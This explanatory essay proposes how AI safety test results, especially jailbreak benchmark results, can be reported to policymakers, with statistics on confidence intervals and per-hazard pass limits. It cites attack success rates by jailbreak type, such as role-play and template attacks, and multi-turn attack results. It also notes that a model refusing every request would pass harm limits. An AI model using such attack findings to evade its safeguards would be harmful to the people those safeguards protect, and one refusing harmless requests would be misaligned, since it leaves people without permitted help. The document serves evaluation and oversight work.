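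In July 2026, testing bodies from nine countries and the EU completed their first joint guide, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* recommends that testers define what they are measuring before they start, check AI judges against human judgments, report margins of error and keep full logs. It also recommends choosing a statistic that suits the purpose, such as the mean for typical performance or the worst case for risk.

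However, the network's guide excludes the interpretation of results. It also excludes red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures), AI agents, and tests of how models tend to behave. It therefore leaves out a large share of safety testing, including tests of refusals and jailbreaks.

The network's guide also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to show internal validity (the result reflects the model and not a flaw in the test), external validity (the result carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility. An evaluation could meet all three requirements and still mislead a minister who sees only an average of its results.

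*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, so that outsiders can judge a test's quality. The Evaluation Cards of Reuel and colleagues, based on 52 papers and interviews, present the same results in two modes. Research mode lists every missing setting, while summary mode, the default, uses plain sentences such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented" and gives each benchmark's purpose and main caveat. The people interviewed mostly liked the cards, but systematic testing with users is still to come.

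The cards also show how incomplete the public record is. Of about 50,000 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a measure, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so readers had no other score to check it against.

*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) calls for publishers to release the result for every test item, labelled with any features that might affect performance. It gives the example of a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but was wrong about 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. With labelled results for each item, anyone can look for such differences, including ones the publisher didn't think of. This is very useful to researchers, but a minister would still need somebody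 to do the analysis.

### A one-page report

A publisher could put the most important information on one page, with eight lines that each prevent a particular mistake:

| Line | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| The decision at issue | Judging a chatbot for voters by how well it resists a persistent attacker |
| What the percentage is a percentage of | Reading a share of test prompts as a share of users |
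| Number of failures and number of responses | Trusting 3 failures in 192 as much as 300 in 19,200 |
| The worst hazard beside the average | Assuming that a good average rules out a very bad result |
| Results after one attempt and after many | Comparing one tester's single attempt with another's best of hundreds |
| The judge's errors for each system | Mistaking a judge's errors for a difference between systems |
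| Comparison with the last version on the same mix of cases | Mistaking a harder or easier test for a change in the system |
| What the testers left out | Treating an untested danger as a safe one |

A model's score on its worst hazard can be far below its average. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reproduces HELM Safety scores for six models, retrieved in November 2025, on a scale where 1 is the best. The models' averages ranged from 0.84 to 0.98, but their scores on HarmBench, one of the five benchmarks in the average, ranged from 0.40 to 0.98. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.91 but scored 0.65 on HarmBench, and Grok 4 averaged 0.84 but scored 0.40. These models are old now, but averaging could hide a weak HarmBench score in a new model too.

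### The page filled in

Version 1.0 of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark shows how the page might look. The decision is invented, and the results come from Maple and colleagues:

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether a public body should add safeguards before using an open-weight model in a public chatbot |
| Percentage of what | Responses that the judge found in violation of the MLCommons standard, from eight open-weight systems together. The 264 prompts are ones that most systems handled safely in screening, so this is not a share of users or of everyday requests |
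| Counts | Without attack, 234 of 2,112 responses (11.1%). Under attack, 18.7% (no count available) |
| Worst hazard | Without attack, sexual content: 39 of 192 (20.3%). Under attack, intellectual property: 22.7%. Most severe hazard, indiscriminate weapons: 7 of 192 (3.6%) without attack and 17.9% under attack |
| Attempts | 18.7% for a single attack on average, and 35.7% for the most effective type. No figure for repeated attempts |
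| Judge's errors | In a labelled set of 859 responses, the judge missed 16.4% of violations and flagged 37.9% of safe responses. No figures for each system |
| Last version | No fair comparison, because the systems, prompts, attacks and judge all changed |
| Left out | Conversations of more than one message, images, AI agents, closed commercial models, specialised advice, and one type of attack that the judge couldn't handle |

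The page could persuade a public body that open-weight models often need extra safeguards, but it couldn't help anyone choose among the eight models because each hazard figure combines the results for all of them.

The line on the worst hazard includes weapons because the hazard with the highest failure rate may not be the most harmful. The publisher should name the most severe hazards before seeing the results. Chance also partly determines which hazard has the highest rate. The 95% interval for sexual content runs from about 15% to 27%, which includes the 17.7% rates for hate and privacy.

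The line on attempts shows why the average across all attacks understates what an attacker can do. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, while encoding the request or altering its wording did so only 12% to 15% of the time. An attacker who started with role-play would therefore succeed almost twice as often as the average suggests, and one who tried every attack on every prompt would succeed at least that often.

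The last line matters because a result from one kind of test may not predict the result of another well. Cisco, which sells AI security products, compared single-message attacks with attacks in longer conversations on 15 models. In the longer conversations, the attack success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4 but fell by about 35 points for Amazon's Nova Lite. The two rates differed by more than 15 points for eight of the 15 models. Because the rate rose for some models and fell for others, an official can't estimate it for longer conversations by adding a fixed amount to the single-message score.

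### Margins of error for small counts

For the three unsafe responses in 192 on violent crimes without attack, the Wilson method, which works well for small counts, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 4.5%. (The interval given earlier, which starts at 0.3%, comes from the more cautious exact method.)

Both intervals are too narrow, because all eight systems answered the same 24 prompts. If a prompt is unusually hard to handle, several systems will probably fail on it, and their failures are partly the same piece of evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, estimates the size of this problem with the design effect, a standard correction in survey research:

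design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of responses in each cluster, and *ρ* measures how similar they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With eight responses per prompt and a *ρ* of 0.1, the 192 responses are equivalent to about 113 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 0.4% to 5.9%. With a *ρ* of 0.3, they are equivalent to about 62, and the interval runs from 0.3% to 8.5%. Kaur treats the design effect as an approximation and prefers to model the clustering directly, but a publisher could at least state *ρ* so that readers can make the rough correction.

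No formula can correct for the way MLCommons screened the prompts.

### What zero failures can show

When a test finds no failures, the rule of three gives a quick upper limit. If a system passes all of *n* independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. The rule follows from the chance that a system with failure rate *p* passes every trial, which is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives

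*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

and for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

A system that passed all 24 prompts for one hazard could still fail on about 12% of similar prompts. Testers need 299 trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1% or more, and almost 3,000 to rule out a rate of 0.1% or more.

Kaur also calculates how much a perfect score should change someone's mind. Suppose an unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.5%. The acceptable model is about 14 times as likely as the unsafe one to pass all 520 prompts in the benchmark AdvBench. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times as likely. A perfect score is therefore strong evidence that a model is acceptable in the first case but very weak evidence in the second, where failures are rarer.

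Kaur then works out how much testing a regulator would need. Suppose the regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying an acceptable one, and initially thinks the model is equally likely to be either. Suppose also that an acceptable model fails half as often as an unsafe one. The model would have to pass 915 trials if an unsafe model fails 1% of the time, and 92,097 if it fails 0.01% of the time. For the rarest and most serious failures, Kaur concludes that officials should ask for other kinds of evidence instead of bigger benchmarks.

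These calculations depend on assumed failure rates, because few developers have published real ones. The rule of three needs no such assumption, so it is more suitable for a one-page report. But a regulator planning a test can use Kaur's method to find out whether a perfect result would be enough to reach a conclusion.

The method also shows how to weigh a failed attack by human experts. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has made one attempt, not 100. How much a failed attempt reveals depends on how often the same kind of attack succeeds against models already known to be safe or unsafe. Suppose a team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails to break a new model, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. If a second team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, five failed attempts raise the odds less than eightfold. Both teams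 have the same success rate against unsafe models, so that rate alone can't distinguish them.

A report can give counts and still omit the most important one. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model, which stated that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a harmful response. The testers had collected five responses to each prompt, but the report didn't give the number of harmful responses among all 1,640. Readers could calculate the share of prompts that failed, with an interval of 0.33% to 3.09%, but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience. In a preliminary review of nine developers' reports, Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact number of failures and an exact total.

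### A limit for each hazard

Officials can decide whether to approve or reject a system without an average score. A regulator can set a maximum failure rate for each hazard and check whether the system stays below all of them. The top of the page could then read "Meets 9 of 11 limits. Fails on weapons and privacy." That is almost as short as a grade, and a good result on defamation can't make up for a bad one on weapons.

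A system should pass only if the upper end of its confidence interval is below the limit. Otherwise, a developer could improve its chances of passing by testing less. For example, we can apply a 5% limit for every hazard to the pooled MLCommons results without attack, ignoring the clustering. Violent crimes would pass because the interval ends at 4.5%. Indiscriminate weapons would fail because the interval extends to 7.3%, even though the observed rate is 3.6%. Under attack, every hazard would fail by a wide margin.

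Showing that a system meets a strict limit on failure rates requires a large test. With 24 prompts per hazard, one system's perfect record can't show that its failure rate on any hazard is below about 12%. A small test can also reject a very good system. Suppose the limit is 1%, and a system's true failure rate is 0.2% on each of 11 hazards. With 299 prompts per hazard, a single failure is enough to miss the limit. The system would pass any given hazard 55% of the time, but all 11 only about once in 700 tests.

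With 1,500 prompts per hazard, the regulator could allow up to eight failures on each. The same system would then pass all 11 hazards about 96% of the time, while a system that failed on 1% of prompts would pass a given hazard less than 4% of the time.

The judge must also be accurate enough to tell whether a system meets the limit. If it wrongly flags 5% of safe responses, every system's measured failure rate will be above 1% unless people check the flagged responses. The regulator would also need a limit on refusals of harmless requests, because a system that refuses everything would meet every other limit.

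Setting limits still involves value judgments, and systems just above and just below a limit get very different verdicts. But people can debate whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable for weapons without also deciding how many privacy failures equal one weapons failure, as a composite score requires.

### Overload and gaming

Eight lines may be too many for a busy official and far too few for an engineer, so publishers can report results in layers. The first layer would give the verdict and any hazards whose results missed their limits, the second would be the one-page report, and the third would hold the full tables and the results for each item. NIST (2025) has proposed "measurement trees" that combine different kinds of test results into a summary that readers can explore. Reuel and colleagues link each score to the benchmark, the part of the benchmark and the scoring rule that produced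 it, so readers can trace a headline figure to its source. Many people will never read past the first layer, so it has to include the worst result and not just a reassuring average.

Developers could try to make the results on the page look better by redrawing the categories. For example, MLCommons could merge sexual content, with 39 failures in 192, and violent crimes, with three. The combined category would have a failure rate of 10.9%, and the highest failure rate on the page would drop from 20.3% to 17.7%, although no system had changed. The regulator or benchmark publisher should therefore set the categories and limits before testing.

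Developers can also train a system on a benchmark's prompts, which is one reason MLCommons keeps its attacks secret. Maple and colleagues expect that developers will still train systems to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the request behind it is harmless. Future versions of the benchmark may test for this separately.

### Cost

Most of the page takes almost no extra work, because testers already have the counts, the results by hazard and the list of exclusions when a test ends. Three lines take more work. Repeated attempts multiply the number of responses, a fair comparison with the last version may require running old systems again, and measuring the judge's errors requires human labels. If MLCommons labelled 200 responses from each of its eight systems, both with and without attacks, it would need 3,200 labels, nearly four times as many as it has now. Labelling them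 at two minutes each would take one person about 107 hours.

Setting limits for each hazard would require larger tests. A test with 1,500 prompts for each of 11 hazards needs 16,500 prompts. This is feasible for a large organisation, since the ordinary MLCommons safety benchmark has more than 24,000 prompts in each language it supports. A small charity or a city council couldn't do the same for every product it considers. Burnell and colleagues suggest weighing the resources needed for detailed analysis against the possible consequences of a failure, which would justify larger tests for weapons than for copyright.

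### Results that could help attackers

Attackers can use detailed results to choose a model and work out how to attack it. Maple and colleagues treat every publication as irreversible and judge it by the worst realistic harm it could cause. Authorised auditors and researchers, but not the public, can see each system's results for each hazard under controlled conditions.

How much detail to publish should depend on the hazard. Maple and colleagues expect never to publish individual systems' results on indiscriminate weapons. Child-safety experts advised them that publishing individual systems' results on child sexual exploitation would help the organisations that respond to it. MLCommons expects to publish those results once it can give margins of error that account for the judge's mistakes.

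This caution makes the benchmark less useful to buyers, who can't see how the model they are considering scored on weapons. As a compromise, a regulator could see the full results and publish only whether each system met its limit. But that would still show attackers which systems failed. For the most dangerous hazards, the regulator could keep a failure confidential until the developer fixes it. This works poorly for open-weight models, because nobody can recall copies people have already downloaded.

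Publishers face a similar conflict over results for individual items. They could release each item's ID number, hazard, language and outcome but keep the prompt secret. Outside researchers could then check the averages and break the results down in new ways by hazard and language. Without the prompts, though, they couldn't add their own labels, which Burnell and colleagues would like them to be able to do.

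### Evidence for each line

The line with the counts is the best supported part of this page. The evidence comes from the trials of drug fact boxes and the experiments that added numerical ranges to official statistics. None of these studies used AI results, and nobody seems to have tested a page like this one on policymakers.

The weather studies show that many people guess wrongly what a percentage refers to when nobody tells them, but not that adding one sentence to explain it would correct the mistake. The experiments with hospital comparisons support putting a few important figures first. They didn't test whether people understand a worst case printed beside an average.

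Tests of AI systems support including the lines on attempts, judge errors and the mix of cases, because they show that all three can change a score or a ranking. A careful analyst therefore needs this information, but we don't know whether an official would understand it. The lines on the decision and on what the testers left out, the limits for each hazard, and the layers are all proposals.

Researchers could test the page fairly cheaply by giving some officials only the average scores of two systems and others the full page, then asking which system they would approve for a particular use. The test would need to include pairs of systems for which the average would lead officials to choose the wrong one. It should also include cases in which the average is a good guide, to find out whether the extra detail leads officials to reject a system that is safe enough.
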